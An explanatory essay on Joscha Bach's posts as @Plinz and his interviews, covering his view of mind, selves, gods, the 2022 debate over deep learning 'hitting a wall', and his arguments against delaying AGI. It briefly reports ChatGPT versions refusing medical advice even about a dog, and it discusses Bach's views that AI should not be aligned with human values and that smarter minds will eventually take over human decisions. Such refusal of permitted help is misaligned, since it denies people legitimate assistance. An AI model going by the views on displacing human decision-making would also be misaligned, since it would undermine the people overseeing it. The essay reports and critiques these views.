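# Joscha Bach's short writing on Twitter/X as @Plinz

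## Who Bach is and how his posts work

Joscha Bach is a German cognitive scientist and AI researcher. He posts as @Plinz on Twitter, which became X in 2023. Most of his posts are short statements about minds, AI, society and ethics. Many are aphorisms, general claims he makes without giving the argument.

Bach was born in Weimar, East Germany, in 1973. He studied computer science at the Humboldt University of Berlin and received a doctorate in cognitive science from Osnabrück in 2007. His doctoral work centred on MicroPsi, a cognitive architecture, which is a program that models how parts of a mind work together, in this case perception, emotion and motivation. Oxford University Press published his book on the subject, *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence*, in 2009. From 2014 to 2016 Bach was mainly at the MIT Media Lab, and Harvard's Program for Evolutionary Dynamics listed him as a research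 scientist until 2019. He then worked at the AI Foundation, Intel and Liquid AI, and by 2025 he was executive director of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness.

### The view of mind behind the posts

Knowing what Bach thinks a mind is makes most of the posts easier to understand. He explained his view at length in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, available in writing as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Joscha Bach*.

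According to Bach, an infant's brain begins by building a model of a world. He compares this model to a game engine, the software that generates the scenery in a game like Minecraft. The brain takes in sensory data and produces a scene that would explain it, with objects, sounds, colours and people. A person experiences this scene as the outside world, and does not directly experience the universe that physics describes. The brain then adds a character to the scene. This character is the self-model, the mind's representation of itself as a person with a past and a future. The rest of the mind sends the character feelings, which give it problems to solve, such as how to get or avoid something.

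More contentiously, Bach holds that a physical system cannot itself be conscious, and that only a simulation running on it can. No single neuron feels anything. He told Fridman that the observer who does the feeling exists only in patterns of interaction between cells. He calls this observer "virtual", but he thinks it still has effects. In another 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*, he described the personal self-model as a story the brain tells itself about a person who does not exist, but added that the story is real in the sense that it drives the organism's behaviour. The self-model also helps with what he calls credit assignment, because an organism that counts yesterday's decisions as its own can learn from them.

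Bach also talks about substrates, the physical materials on which minds run, such as brains or chips. If the mind is software, the substrate matters only for what it allows the software to do. He tells his interviewer that people are already uploaded, onto a poor-quality monkey brain.

Calling the simulation the place where experience happens does not explain why running a game engine with a character in it should feel like anything. Bach also does not think that describing an observer is enough for consciousness. Asked about ChatGPT on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he allowed that its apparent consciousness might count for little more than that of a character in a novel. In people, he said, the self-observing part keeps a self-organising system coherent from moment to moment, which a language model does not need. He therefore claims consciousness only for simulations that serve this function,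 and he thinks researchers should build small systems to find out which ones do.

### Agents and thermostats

Bach also uses "agent" in his own sense, which he explained in 2021 in an earlier interview with the same host, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Joscha Bach*. He started from control theory, the study of devices that hold some quantity steady. Such a device has a target value, called the set point. A sensor measures how far the quantity is from the set point, and a controller operates an effector, such as a boiler, to push the quantity back as the environment keeps disturbing it. The simplest example is a thermostat, which corrects the present deviation but has no model of anything, so it cannot start warming a room ahead of a cold night.

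A controller may instead have to keep the deviation small over years. If *x* is the measured value and *s* is the set point, the thermostat acts to reduce the gap |*x* − *s*| at the next moment, while the far-sighted controller acts to reduce the sum of all such gaps over a long time. These aims can conflict. Bach's example is a person whose set point is a comfortable life and who may have to be uncomfortable first. To weigh the present against the future, the controller must predict what will happen, which requires a model of its surroundings. Its own actions are part of that future, so a capable enough controller ends up modelling itself as well.

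Bach defines an agent as "a controller with a set point generator" because it produces its own targets, unlike a thermostat, whose target a person sets. In the 2023 interview he traced the targets of living things to their needs. He estimated that hundreds of these needs are physiological, dozens social and a few cognitive. They steer a person through built-in reflexes until the person learns to replace them with higher goals. The same interest in motivation went into MicroPsi.

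It is harder to say where agents begin. A heating system that learns a family's habits, picks its own temperatures and starts up before the frost seems to fit the definition, if only as a very simple agent. Bach would probably accept this, since he told Fridman in 2021 that agents are "a class of models that we use to interpret" parts of the universe, and not necessarily things in it. When Angela Merkel acted for Germany, an observer could treat either Germany or Merkel as the agent, and her cells are agents too. Bach thinks interesting agents are rare below the level of life. This broad usage lets him describe nations and even ecosystems in the same terms as people, so anyone who takes "agent" to mean a conscious person will misread him.

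### What the short form does

Short philosophical sayings are much older than Twitter. In *The best books on Aphorisms*, Warburton interviews Andrew Hui and credits him with the first full book on the theory of the aphorism, subtitled "From Confucius to Twitter". Readers have puzzled over sayings like Heraclitus's "nature loves to hide" for some 2,500 years, partly because no argument came with them.

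In *Aphorism and twitter* (2022), the social theorist Steve Fuller says Twitter's length limit trains writers to put the most meaning into the fewest words. He distinguishes vague sentences, which have no definite meaning, from aphorisms, which are ambiguous because they have several meanings that exclude one another. Sometimes an ironic meaning reverses the obvious one. He thinks reposting with a comment arguably turns this ambiguity into a weapon. Fuller does not discuss Bach, but his description fits Bach's posts.

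In one post, Bach advised anyone with a choice between creating, consuming and redistributing to "always go for creation". The post alone could be read as criticism of the welfare state, but his explanation to Fridman in 2023 suggests fairly modest advice about how to live. He described East Germany after its collapse, when he and his friends could not afford restaurants or cinema tickets and so opened their own café and cinema. He found this far more satisfying than buying the same things from a chain. He also pointed to the condition at the start of the sentence, saying that people do not always have the choice and that a society needs some people to look after distribution.

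Bach said on the same Lex Fridman Podcast that he uses Twitter as "an interactive notebook in which I explore possibilities" rather than as a tool of publication, and that he does not entirely believe everything he puts there. He had made a similar admission in a post: "Since I think autonomously these thoughts cannot always be very good." These admissions are candid, but a passing idea and a settled conviction still look the same to readers when he states both flatly, and he can always call the ones that turn out to be wrong explorations. His interviews help because interviewers ask him for his premises.

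### Barbie and Oppenheimer

*Barbie*, a comedy about the doll, opened in the summer of 2023 on the same day as *Oppenheimer*, Christopher Nolan's drama about the physicist who led the building of the atomic bomb. Bach posted that he would say it even if it hurt: "Barbie was a way better movie than Oppenheimer." A few days later, Michaël, the host of The Inside View, said the post had "divided the entire world". He was joking about the scale, and gave no figures and quoted no replies.

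On its own, the claim could be a statement of taste, an argument about gender politics, or a comment on AI, since people in the field were comparing their work to the atomic bomb at the time. Michaël wondered whether Bach disliked *Oppenheimer* because he disliked the parallel with AI. Bach answered that he had really liked the film.

Bach said the film's acting and camera work were great, though the music drowned out the dialogue. His actual complaint was that the story went about as one would expect and its characters were all driven by a sense of their own importance. *Barbie* interested him as a sign of how Hollywood's view of gender was changing. In Barbieland the dolls are judges, presidents and chief executives, and every Ken is an accessory. Then the main Barbie starts to fear death, which Bach takes to mean that getting everything one wants leads nowhere in particular. She goes to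 the real world to find the girl who plays with her, but the girl hates Barbie. The girl's mother was the one who had played with the doll, and the promise has not worked out for her either. Ken discovers that men in the real world can command respect and tries to set up a patriarchy at home, which also fails. Barbie apologises to him for how she treated him but still does not want him.

Bach concludes that the film rejects every simple ideology it presents, including the doll's kind of feminism and Ken's men's movement, because the world is too complicated for a single narrative. The characters can only look closely at what they feel and experience.

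This is a real argument, but nobody could have recovered it from the post, and it supports a different claim from the one Bach posted. He granted that *Oppenheimer* had the better pictures and possibly more rewatch value, so "way better" meant something like "more significant for the culture". Someone who defended Nolan's film for its craft would not have been contradicting him, though neither side could have known that from the post. Michaël had not seen *Barbie* and did not press him on this reading. It is impossible to tell whether Bach had the whole argument in mind when he wrote the post or worked some of it out while answering.

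### Twitter as a place to write

Bach has mixed feelings about the platform. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023, he said that people should probably spend less time on it. He found it so useful and addictive that he had decided to make it "an art form and thought form". He asked listeners not to follow him because he already had too many followers. As the account grew, more strangers felt free to abuse him and he had to block more of them. He said that his own corner of Twitter was still extremely pleasant, but that a few steps outside it people did not treat each other as members of a civilised society.

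Bach had hoped that Elon Musk, who bought the company in October 2022, would provide tools that let users organise themselves, to the point where Twitter could "become sentient". He conceded that this may have been a pipe dream from the start. Instead he saw Musk making unwise decisions under enormous pressure. He thought the head of a social media company should keep his opinions on cultural disputes to himself, and that experiments which work in a car company turn out very differently in what he called a digital society. He compared Musk to a pope and said that Twitter had more active members than the Catholic Church. Whether that is true depends on what counts as "active", since the Church has well over a billion baptised members.

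His example was Twitter blocking people over links to Mastodon, a rival network. He mentioned "Paul", meaning Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator. *Twitter suspends account of Paul Graham* (Mollman, 2022) confirms that Twitter suspended Graham's account on 18 December 2022 after he tweeted about a Mastodon link, and that he had supported Musk until then. Bach was guessing when he said that Graham had provoked the ban on purpose to show Musk that it went against any idea of free speech.

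People who do not use Twitter know many of Bach's posts from interviews and reposts. Lex Fridman read a long series of them aloud in 2023. A post repeated this way loses its date, its replies and whatever Bach was reacting to, which matters because, as Fuller points out, an aphorism gets its significance from its context. In an interview, though, the listener also gets Bach's explanation, usually in answer to a friendly question. The best-known example is the opening of his 2021 appearance on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where the first question was about a post in which Bach called himself a piece of software running on an ape's brain. The wording can also change. In the transcript of one post that Fridman read out in 2023, humanity is an "exploitative" child, but Bach had called the species "explorative" earlier in the same conversation, and that is very likely what he wrote.

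## Posts on the self, groups and gods

### The random ape

In one post, Bach says that when life feels unbearable, he reminds himself that he is not a person. "I am a piece of software running on the brain of a random ape", he writes, adding that this will last a few decades and that there are worse brains to run on. Lex Fridman read the post out at the start of Bach's second appearance on his podcast, released on 21 August 2021, and called its subject the darkest of topics.

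When asked about depression on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Bach said that everybody has low points and that he had wanted to capture that state and a way of dealing with it. He claims that the person is a representation, the self-model that a brain places in its simulated world. Memories and expectations attach to this self-model, and he thinks they cause most unhappiness, because people suffer when something didn't go as they wanted or when they expect that it won't. He considers the present moment mostly fine. He compares people to the robots in the TV series *Westworld*, who discover that their memories and desires keep them in a loop and that they do not have to act on them.

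Bach says that when someone stops taking things personally, what remains is the state of being conscious. He calls this a software state and says software has no identity. If a spreadsheet program runs on two laptops, it makes little sense to ask which laptop has the real one. Bach thinks consciousness is similar, in that the same principle operates in everyone and each instance runs on a brain it did not choose, which is why the ape is "random".

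This probably helps most with regret and worry. It does much less for someone with a toothache, or for a depressed person whose trouble is the present itself, though Bach said only that the present "rarely" makes people unhappy. In 2023 he told The Inside View that he often cannot escape suffering unless he is awake enough to modify what he called his own source code.

### The monkey and the elephant

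If the person is a representation, it isn't obvious who makes a person's decisions. Bach compares the arrangement to a little monkey sitting on an elephant. The elephant is the whole agent, a large perceptual system joined to a motivational system that supplies the drive. The monkey is consciousness, which directs attention to features of the scene and keeps an indexed memory of what it attended to. People experience this memory as their stream of consciousness. The monkey can prod the elephant one way or another but can't supply the drive itself, and sometimes the elephant walks off in a completely different direction.

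Bach had explained the monkey's use in his first interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, on 13 June 2020. Artificial neural networks learn by slightly adjusting a great many connections, over far more examples than a person could get through in a lifetime. People take a shortcut by using attention to pick out the part of their thinking that probably needs to change. They store it with the result they expect and come back to it later. A cook whose sauce curdles can suspect the heat, remember the suspicion and lower the flame next time. So the monkey can change what the elephant does in future even when it has little control over the elephant now.

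Bach does not think the monkey should have full control anyway. In 2023 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the mind outside the personal self is usually smarter than conscious reasoning. His example is a business deal that looks better the more one reasons about it but still feels off. He also suspects that people are not born able to choose their feelings because they would cheat, making themselves content before they were wise enough to know what they were ignoring.

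When Fridman asked in 2021 whether free will is an illusion, Bach said no, "it's a model, and it's a construct". In his view, a person has to bet on one option without knowing which is best, and free will is how the mind represents itself making that bet. In his example, a parent who does not understand a child sees the child making choices, while a parent who understands the child completely can predict each choice and sees automatic behaviour.

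On Bach's account, the child's freedom depends on how clever the parent is, which seems odd. He answers that the child is still uncertain and still has to decide, so the child's own model remains the right one for it to use. In his view, something can therefore be a construct without being a mistake.

### Brains all the way down

Jeff Hawkins had just published a theory of intelligence called *A Thousand Brains* when he appeared on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Jeff Hawkins*), four episodes before Bach. According to Pedersen's summary, also titled *A Thousand Brains* (2025), the cortex contains thousands of small columns. When someone touches a coffee cup, each column builds its own model of the cup, and the columns then vote. As Fridman recalled it, Bach joked that it's "brains all the way down", a play on the old story in which the world rests on a turtle, which stands on another turtle, and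 so on for ever. Fridman took this as playful mockery. The joke contains a real objection, since explaining a brain by pointing to smaller brains only postpones the explanation, although Hawkins could reply that a column is much simpler than a brain.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman then asked whether it is *agents* all the way down. Bach suspected that it has to be, in a world where things organise themselves, but he stopped at the living cell. He said that a cell contains a tape of DNA and the machinery to read and write it, so it can perform arbitrary computations. A membrane separates the cell from its environment, which the cell draws on to keep its chemistry out of equilibrium, and it dies when it reaches equilibrium. Control systems that arise by chance below this level rarely have enough computing power to make an interesting model of the world.

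In Bach's account, cells are agents that can combine into larger ones. The cells in a body benefit when their behaviour is coherent, so they evolve ways of regulating one another and act as if they had a common goal. An observer can't keep track of trillions of cells, but can predict what the body will do by assuming that goal. Bach applies the same reasoning to countries. He said that Merkel, then the chancellor, was to some extent Germany in her own mind, because her actions changed the country's destiny.

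The "as if" test is loose. Spectators leaving a stadium all move towards the exits, but treating them as one agent explains no more than saying that each of them wants to go home. Germany is a better candidate because its government sets targets, collects statistics and changes policy when it misses the targets. That is roughly what Bach means by an agent, and his definition does not require Germany to feel anything.

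Bach has also speculated that people can combine more closely than fellow citizens do. In a post that Fridman read out in 2023, he suggested that we "don't end at the self" but share a representation of the universe with other observers. He explained on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people who are physically close pick up signals from each other's whole bodies, and that their nervous systems may begin to resonate and share some of their states. He also raised telepathy. He does not know whether it exists, but said that a laboratory should be able to detect it if it does. As evidence, he mentioned people's reports of sensing a distant partner's or child's accident, and he acknowledged that these could be false memories. His account of groups does not depend on any of this, because people can coordinate by talking.

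### Gods and the Dalai Lama

Bach told The Inside View in 2023 that gods exist in the same sense as personal selves. In his view, both are models of agency, but a personal self is in one brain and a god is spread over several. He had defined a god this way on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020.

According to Bach, a group gets a god when its members believe they should coordinate to reach as much harmony as they can. The group then begins to behave as an agent, and its members can model that agent in their minds. A villager might wonder what her community expects of her, give the community a character and a name, and imagine its answer. Bach thinks this is what talking to God means. If her neighbours consult a similar model and act on it, the imagined agent affects what the village does.

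Bach's main example is the Dalai Lama, who in his view identifies as a form of government rather than a human being. When one Dalai Lama dies, his advisers choose a suitable successor and teach him what it is like to be the Dalai Lama. The successor learns about his past lives from his predecessors' journals and from the advisers. Bach said in 2020 that to kill the Dalai Lama you would have to kill his tradition. He sees most people as a little like this too, since something of them continues in their children, their ideas or the society they identify with. The Dalai Lama occupies only one brain at a time, unlike other gods, which run on many at once.

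Tibetan Buddhists are unlikely to accept journals and advisers as a full account of rebirth. Christians and Muslims would object more strongly, because they believe God created the world and therefore existed before any brains did. Bach's god would disappear with the last person who modelled it. An atheist could therefore agree with nearly everything he says about gods and still deny that God exists. Bach thinks many atheists believe in a god anyway. He describes them as Protestants who protest more, because they reject the name, mythology and institution but still want to serve a "greater whole".

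The comparison with selves is also weak in one respect, because a self-model guides one body and draws on one set of memories, while the copies of a god are in separate heads and can drift apart. Bach answered in 2020 that people who receive the same specification will arrive at compatible structures, because information processing has mathematical constraints. The long history of religious schism suggests that people with compatible structures can still disagree a great deal.

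### Seven stages of lucidity

In one post, Bach divides the growth of self-awareness into seven stages. Fridman opened their 2023 conversation on the Lex Fridman Podcast with this post, and Bach went through the stages.

| Stage | Bach's label | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reactive survival (infant) | The brain builds a model of the world but has no personal self yet. |
| 2 | Personal self (young child) | A character appears in that world, with feelings that give it problems to solve. |
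| 3 | Social self (adolescent, domesticated adult) | People see themselves from the group's point of view and absorb its opinions. |
| 4 | Rational agency (self-direction) | People understand that a claim is true or false whatever others believe. |
| 5 | Self-authoring (full adult, wisdom) | People treat their values as means to a world they would like, and their identity as a costume they can change. |
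| 6 | Enlightenment | The mind observes the personal self from outside and notices that it is a representation. |
| 7 | Transcendence | The mind fully understands how it works and can enter other forms in which it could run. |

Bach took the idea of stages from the psychologist Robert Kegan, who describes the self as developing while people gradually become aware of how their own minds work. But Bach is "not even sure if it's a very good developmental model", and his own children did not progress in quite this way. He thinks people can return to a stage or be in several at once, and that many nerds, himself included, skip the third. He felt extremely lonely until he entered a mathematics school in ninth grade and met others like him. He learned to feel part of a group only later, partly through meditation and close relationships. He calls the seventh stage more or less hypothetical and does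 not think people can reach it yet.

He therefore uses the list as a framework for talking about minds, and he says later stages are not better. His labels make this hard to believe, because he calls someone who is happy at stage three a "domesticated adult", while "full adult" and "wisdom" come two stages later.

The sixth stage is the closest to the random-ape post. Some meditators feel that they have become one with the universe, but Bach thinks they are still experiencing a model inside their own brains. To him, enlightenment is more mundane and means noticing that everything one experiences is a representation. He suggests looking at your own face in a mirror until you see only geometry. Bach thinks very few people have experienced their own self as a representation, though anybody can repeat the idea.

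### Does a constructed self matter less?

In the conversation with The Inside View, Bach says that a new person comes into being in the brain every morning after deep sleep. This person has yesterday's memories and has to live with yesterday's decisions, but Bach considers identity beyond the present moment a fiction. He says that "we lose the fear of death" if we give up this fiction, and he also uses the idea to argue against the fear of AI.

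But in the same answer he calls the self-model "implemented and real". Rutt, in *EP 334 Worldviews*, lists "to be real means to be implemented" among the ideas Bach discussed in a later interview. The self is real by that definition. Money is also a construct, yet people who lose their savings have lost something. Bach could answer that the model is real and only its sameness over time is made up. Even then, sleep differs from death in an important way, because someone wakes up tomorrow with my memories, plans and attachments, and nobody does after my death.

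The philosopher Dan Zahavi would object to an earlier step in the argument, the claim that a conscious state without identity remains when the person is gone. He holds that experience has a first-personal character, which he calls the experiential self. Many changing experiences can share it, so it is not reducible to any one of them. He contrasts this with Galen Strawson's view that every distinct experience has its own experiencer, so that one human being may have a vast number of short-lived selves. Bach's remark that he exists only in the now is close to Strawson's view. If Zahavi is right, a self remains even when the story about the person is removed.

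The best reply comes from Thomas Metzinger, the philosopher whose position most resembles Bach's. He told ALIUS Research that selves do not exist as independent substances. There is only the content of a self-model, although the experience of being a self is real. On this view, experience is first-personal because of how the brain represents things, and it needs no further owner. Bach adds that people can be conscious without a self in some dreams and meditative states, aware only that they are aware.

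Zahavi could accept those cases, because his experiential self is much thinner than the personal self that disappears in them. The disagreement is then largely about whether something so thin should count as a self, and settling it would not determine how much anyone should mind dying.

Researchers can test whether giving up the self removes the fear of death. In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) started from the British philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that people who stop believing in a unified, lasting self should fear death less. They asked 520 people how connected they expected to be with their future selves, from 0 for completely different to 100 for exactly the same. The average answer for one week, one year and five years ahead was 78.7 among Americans and 6.1 among Tibetan Buddhist monastics. All 60 monastics answered zero for five years ahead. In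 a related survey, 95 per cent of the monastics said that the absence of a lasting self helped them cope with death.

The monastics feared death significantly more than any other group, including the Americans, Hindus and lay Buddhists, although the researchers had expected them to fear it least. They were also the least willing to give up a slightly longer life so that somebody else could live longer. Lion's Roar's *Study Suggests Tibetan Buddhist Monastics Have an Above-average Fear of Death* adds that their fear of self-annihilation, which the doctrine should relieve, was especially high. The researchers speculated that the fear of death may be too instinctive for a philosophical belief to control.

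The result does not prove that the doctrine makes people afraid, since monastics differ from the other groups in many ways and fearful people may be drawn to monasteries. Bach could also say that these monastics, who were still in training, had accepted a belief without reaching his sixth stage. He may be right, but most readers of his post are in the same position. In his terms, the monkey can be quite sure that there is no lasting self while the elephant is still terrified of dying.

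## Disputes about AI progress and AI risk, 2022 to 2023

### The wall

On 10 March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in Nautilus magazine. Deep learning, the method behind nearly all recent AI, trains large neural networks on examples. Marcus argued that making the networks bigger would not produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Many people in the field made fun of the title. On 9 April, in a post preserved in Scene Wiki's *Gary Marcus*, he addressed four of them by their Twitter names: Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Yann LeCun of Meta, and @Plinz. "Each of you ridiculed my recent title", he wrote, and told them the article was really about compositionality.

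Bach posted a meme that Marcus describes as a "stomping robot". It is a good joke about the article's title, but it gives no reason to think the article was wrong. Marcus called it the funniest of the lot in *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?* and later called it his personal favourite in *26 months of ridicule and failure*, where he adds that Elon Musk had just reposted it to an audience of millions.

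Compositionality is the ability to combine known parts correctly. Someone who understands "a red cube on a blue cube" also understands "a blue cube on a red cube", without having seen either. Ten colours and ten shapes give 100 coloured objects and 10,000 ways to put one on another, so nobody can learn every scene separately. In 2022 the image generator DALL-E 2 often drew the right objects in the wrong arrangement. It processed captions with a network trained to match pictures with descriptions. Identifying both cubes is usually enough to make a match, so the network tended not to record which one was on top.

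The argument continued in May, when Google announced a rival generator, Imagen. Marcus pointed out on Twitter that such systems could draw an astronaut riding a horse but not a horse riding an astronaut. According to Marcus's *Horse rides astronaut*, Bach was the first to reply. He tried the prompt on DALL-E and partly acknowledged the point, but also made excuses for the system.

A bet gives the best record of what happened next. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader $100 that image models would handle at least three of five difficult prompts by June 2025. One asked for a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. A model passed a prompt if one of its ten attempts was right in every detail. Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives these results:

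| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | Evaluators at the data company Surge |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, confirmed by the writer Gwern |

Alexander claimed victory in September 2022, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, by counting three of Imagen's pictures as correct. The Surge evaluators were stricter. In 2025, GPT-4o got all of the bet's prompts right on the first try, though it failed a longer prompt about a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven.

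In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but denied that the models had mastered compositionality, since companies could have trained them on Alexander's five prompts, which had been public for three years. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, and it failed four times in a row. But the same model succeeded when he asked for a nightclub scene with a scientist holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it, which memorising the five prompts would not explain.

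Marcus also mentioned poor results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that includes a section on compositionality. Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent on it. Later OpenAI models scored far higher. Marcus predicted that failures like the three-headed bear would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, and he may turn out to be right. But progress on compositionality did not stop, so the people who laughed at the word "wall" in the title were right on that point.

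In 2023 Bach told The Inside View that deep learning was the first idea that worked at scale, but probably not the only one. He thought the brain works on different principles, since it needs far less data than deep learning does. But he also suspected that a hundred language models, each acting a little like a brain area, might already be enough for AGI. He thought AGI could arrive any day or take 80 years, and leaned towards the next few years.

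### A doomer who likes AGI

In 2022 Michaël Trazzi of The Inside View made a meme modeled on the political compass. It sorted people by whether they expected AGI within about ten years and whether they expected it to turn out well by default. Trazzi, who had heard Bach speak for perhaps an hour, placed him near Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who argues that superhuman AI will very probably kill everyone. People who expect AI to end in catastrophe are called "doomers" online.

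Bach replied that he was not sure how he felt about this. He wrote, "I self identify as a longtermist doomer who thinks AGI is good". A longtermist gives great weight to the distant future.

Bach uses "doomer" in an unusual sense, which explains the apparent contradiction. He said on The Inside View that people will eventually share the planet with smarter, more conscious minds, which will make many of the decisions people make now. Someone who wants people to stay in charge could call that doom, but Bach expects the decisions to be better. When Trazzi read out a listener's question about the probability of doom, Bach said it was 1, given enough time. He said that even in the best case, humanity gradually evolves into something whose concerns present-day people would not share.

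Bach was less cheerful about the AI that companies were building. Trazzi asked whether AI would make the right decisions by default, and Bach said no. He compared current systems to golems, the clay servants of Jewish legend, which follow whatever script someone puts under their tongue and might be hard to stop if the script is wrong. So "AGI is good" is a claim about well-built AGI, and Yudkowsky could accept that claim too. They disagree about how likely people are to build it well, but this isn't apparent from the post.

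In the interview, Bach called it possible, but not very likely, that AGI would deliberately exterminate humanity, though he gave no numerical probability. He thought it extremely unlikely that people would wipe out life on Earth and leave nothing behind.

### Locusts

With only this optimism, Bach might still have agreed to go slowly, but he is in more of a hurry because he thinks technological civilisation is likely to collapse anyway. He told Trazzi, "Per default, we are dead".

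Bach compares people to locusts. In his account, locusts are harmless grasshoppers most of the time, but once enough of them start to breed fast and strip the land, the others do the same, because restraint would only leave them with less food. They all end up worse off. Bach admits that he might have the biology wrong, and biologists usually describe crowding itself as the trigger. The comparison with people does not depend on that detail. A country that consumes less to protect the environment may lose ground to countries that don't.

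Bach pointed out that modern comfort has existed for only three or four generations. He said that a large land animal caught at random today is probably a cow or a human, and that life on Earth has become more uniform and more brittle as a result. In his view, governments cannot plan far ahead because the world changes faster than they can predict. He hoped AGI would help by letting people see the consequences of a purchase or a law before they make it.

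Trazzi asked how likely it was that half of humanity would die within 50 years from causes other than AI. Bach said he could not estimate this. Trazzi replied that climate change and similar problems were concerning but did not come close to showing that everyone dies by default. Trazzi is right about the next few decades. A civilisation can be unsustainable over a million years and still have several centuries to be careful with AI.

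The comparison to locusts also fits AI development rather well. Bach said that any power without AGI risks being controlled by one that has it, so all the major players have an incentive to experiment. If people cannot restrain themselves in burning coal, they will probably find it just as hard in building AGI, which can help them with anything else only if they first build it well.

### Delay and regulation

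Trazzi said that Yudkowsky wanted to delay AGI until people could build it safely. Bach asked whether anything had ever got better because people delayed it. "It just happens later or not at all", he said. Trazzi offered the Cuban missile crisis as an example, when leaders held back from nuclear war. Bach answered that nobody had planned a war and then postponed it.

His own examples were cars and the internet. Engineers made cars safer by building them and learning from what went wrong. If governments had slowed the internet down until they could rule out pornography, piracy and misinformation, it would have become useless. Instead they outlawed particular harms as they appeared. Bach wants the same for AI. He thinks companies that employ a "red team" to look for dangers also need a "green team" to work out what people lose when a company prevents something. He told Trazzi about a dog owner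 who got a correct diagnosis from ChatGPT after the vets had run out of ideas. He said later versions refused to give medical advice, even about a dog.

Bach does not oppose all regulation. He said that as president he would require every new law to come with a measurable prediction and would repeal it automatically if the prediction failed. His example of a bad law was the European data protection law, whose most visible result is the cookie banner. He also thought that AI laboratories should have safety protocols like those in biotechnology.

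Medicine provides a better counterexample than Cuba. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, held back approval of thalidomide while she asked for more safety data. In the meantime doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. The delay helped because people used it to learn about the drug's harms. Bach has a point that delay without research would have achieved nothing.

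Waiting for harm also works only if someone can repair the harm afterwards. After a fatal car crash, for example, people can improve the brakes. But if an existential risk came about, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, nobody could make such repairs. Bach acknowledged that AI could be the first technology for which the usual pattern fails, but said that this would be "somewhat surprising".

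He also doubts that a slowdown is possible. Governments might have to ban powerful chips and even give up some existing models. Researchers might then look for methods that need less computing power, which could be more dangerous because more people could use them. He does not see nuclear treaties as an encouraging precedent. In his view, they mostly let countries that had the bomb keep it from others, and Ukraine gave up its arsenal for promises that nobody enforced. These objections are serious against a permanent worldwide ban but weaker against a delay of a few years, which a handful of leading companies could bring about without stopping everyone else.

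### Photosynthesis

Trazzi then asked whether Bach would let his family die if a thousand AGIs could come into existence. Bach answered by comparing AGI to photosynthesis. Before photosynthesis, he said, life was mostly thin films of microbes and things living off chemicals at undersea vents. Photosynthesis gave life a new source of energy and much later made animals and people possible. He imagined an early microbe that foresaw this and asked whether everyone should wait a few billion years, since the change would displace so many of them. In his view, a world without AGI would be like a world without photosynthesis.

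Trazzi liked the story but changed the odds. He imagined that the microbes had a button with a 10 per cent chance of turning them into the new kind of life and a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone, and he did not think they would press it.

Suppose the present world is worth 1, extinction 0 and the transformed world *V*. With a 10 per cent chance of success, pressing the button is worth 0.1 × *V* on average, so it beats never pressing only if *V* is more than 10. Bach might accept that, since a forest is much more interesting than a film of microbes. But Trazzi wanted to press later rather than never. If 30 years of safety research raised the chance of success to 20 per cent, waiting would double the expected value of pressing, however large *V* was.

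Bach's best reply is that the button may not be there in 30 years. He told Trazzi that if the current boom ended in another AI winter, a long slump in funding and interest, this "might have been our last chance" to build AI. If civilisation had a 1 per cent chance each year of losing the ability to build it, the chance of still having that ability after 30 years would be 0.99³⁰, or about 74 per cent. Research would then have to raise the odds from 10 to at least 13.5 per cent to make the wait worthwhile. At 5 per cent a year, it would have to raise them to about 47 per cent. The case for hurrying therefore depends on how soon civilisation will lose the ability, and Bach said he could not give that number.

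Bach also assumed the outcome he and Trazzi were arguing about when he chose photosynthesis as his analogy. People know photosynthesis turned out well because they exist as a result of it. A microbe at the time could not have known, and if some earlier innovation had killed everything, nobody would be here to use it as an analogy. Bach did not dispute Trazzi's figures or offer his own, and instead turned to the forests in *The Lord of the Rings*.

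### The longest game

In AI research, alignment means making a system's goals and behaviour fit what it ought to pursue. People often take that to be human values, but Bach disagrees. He told Trazzi that people are a transient, egotistical and stupid species, and called them "basically paperclip maximizers", after the imaginary AI that turns the whole world into paperclips.

In a post that Trazzi showed him, Bach started from the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who by Bach's account defines God as the best possible agent, among other things. Bach concluded that "we should align AI or AGI with God, the longest player". He used "God" in roughly the same sense as when he discusses the gods of human groups, to mean an agent that emerges when many individuals serve it. The longest game is his phrase for holding off disorder as long as possible. Living things do this when they eat or repair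 themselves, and an agent that plans further ahead can do it for longer. Bach thinks any sufficiently wise mind could discover that it should play this game, and would then find natural allies in others that have discovered this too.

Bach explained the idea with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do well if both cooperate, but each can do better by cheating. Suppose each player scores 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, while a player who cheats a cooperative partner scores 5. In a single round, cheating scores more. But suppose each round has a probability *p* of being followed by another, and a player who has been cheated never cooperates again. Cooperating then scores an average total of 3/(1 − *p*) and cheating scores 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*), so cooperating does at least as well when *p* is at least one half. Bach concluded that one should basically never cheat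 in an infinite game, and suggested that people treat each other as if they had to look each other in the face for eternity.

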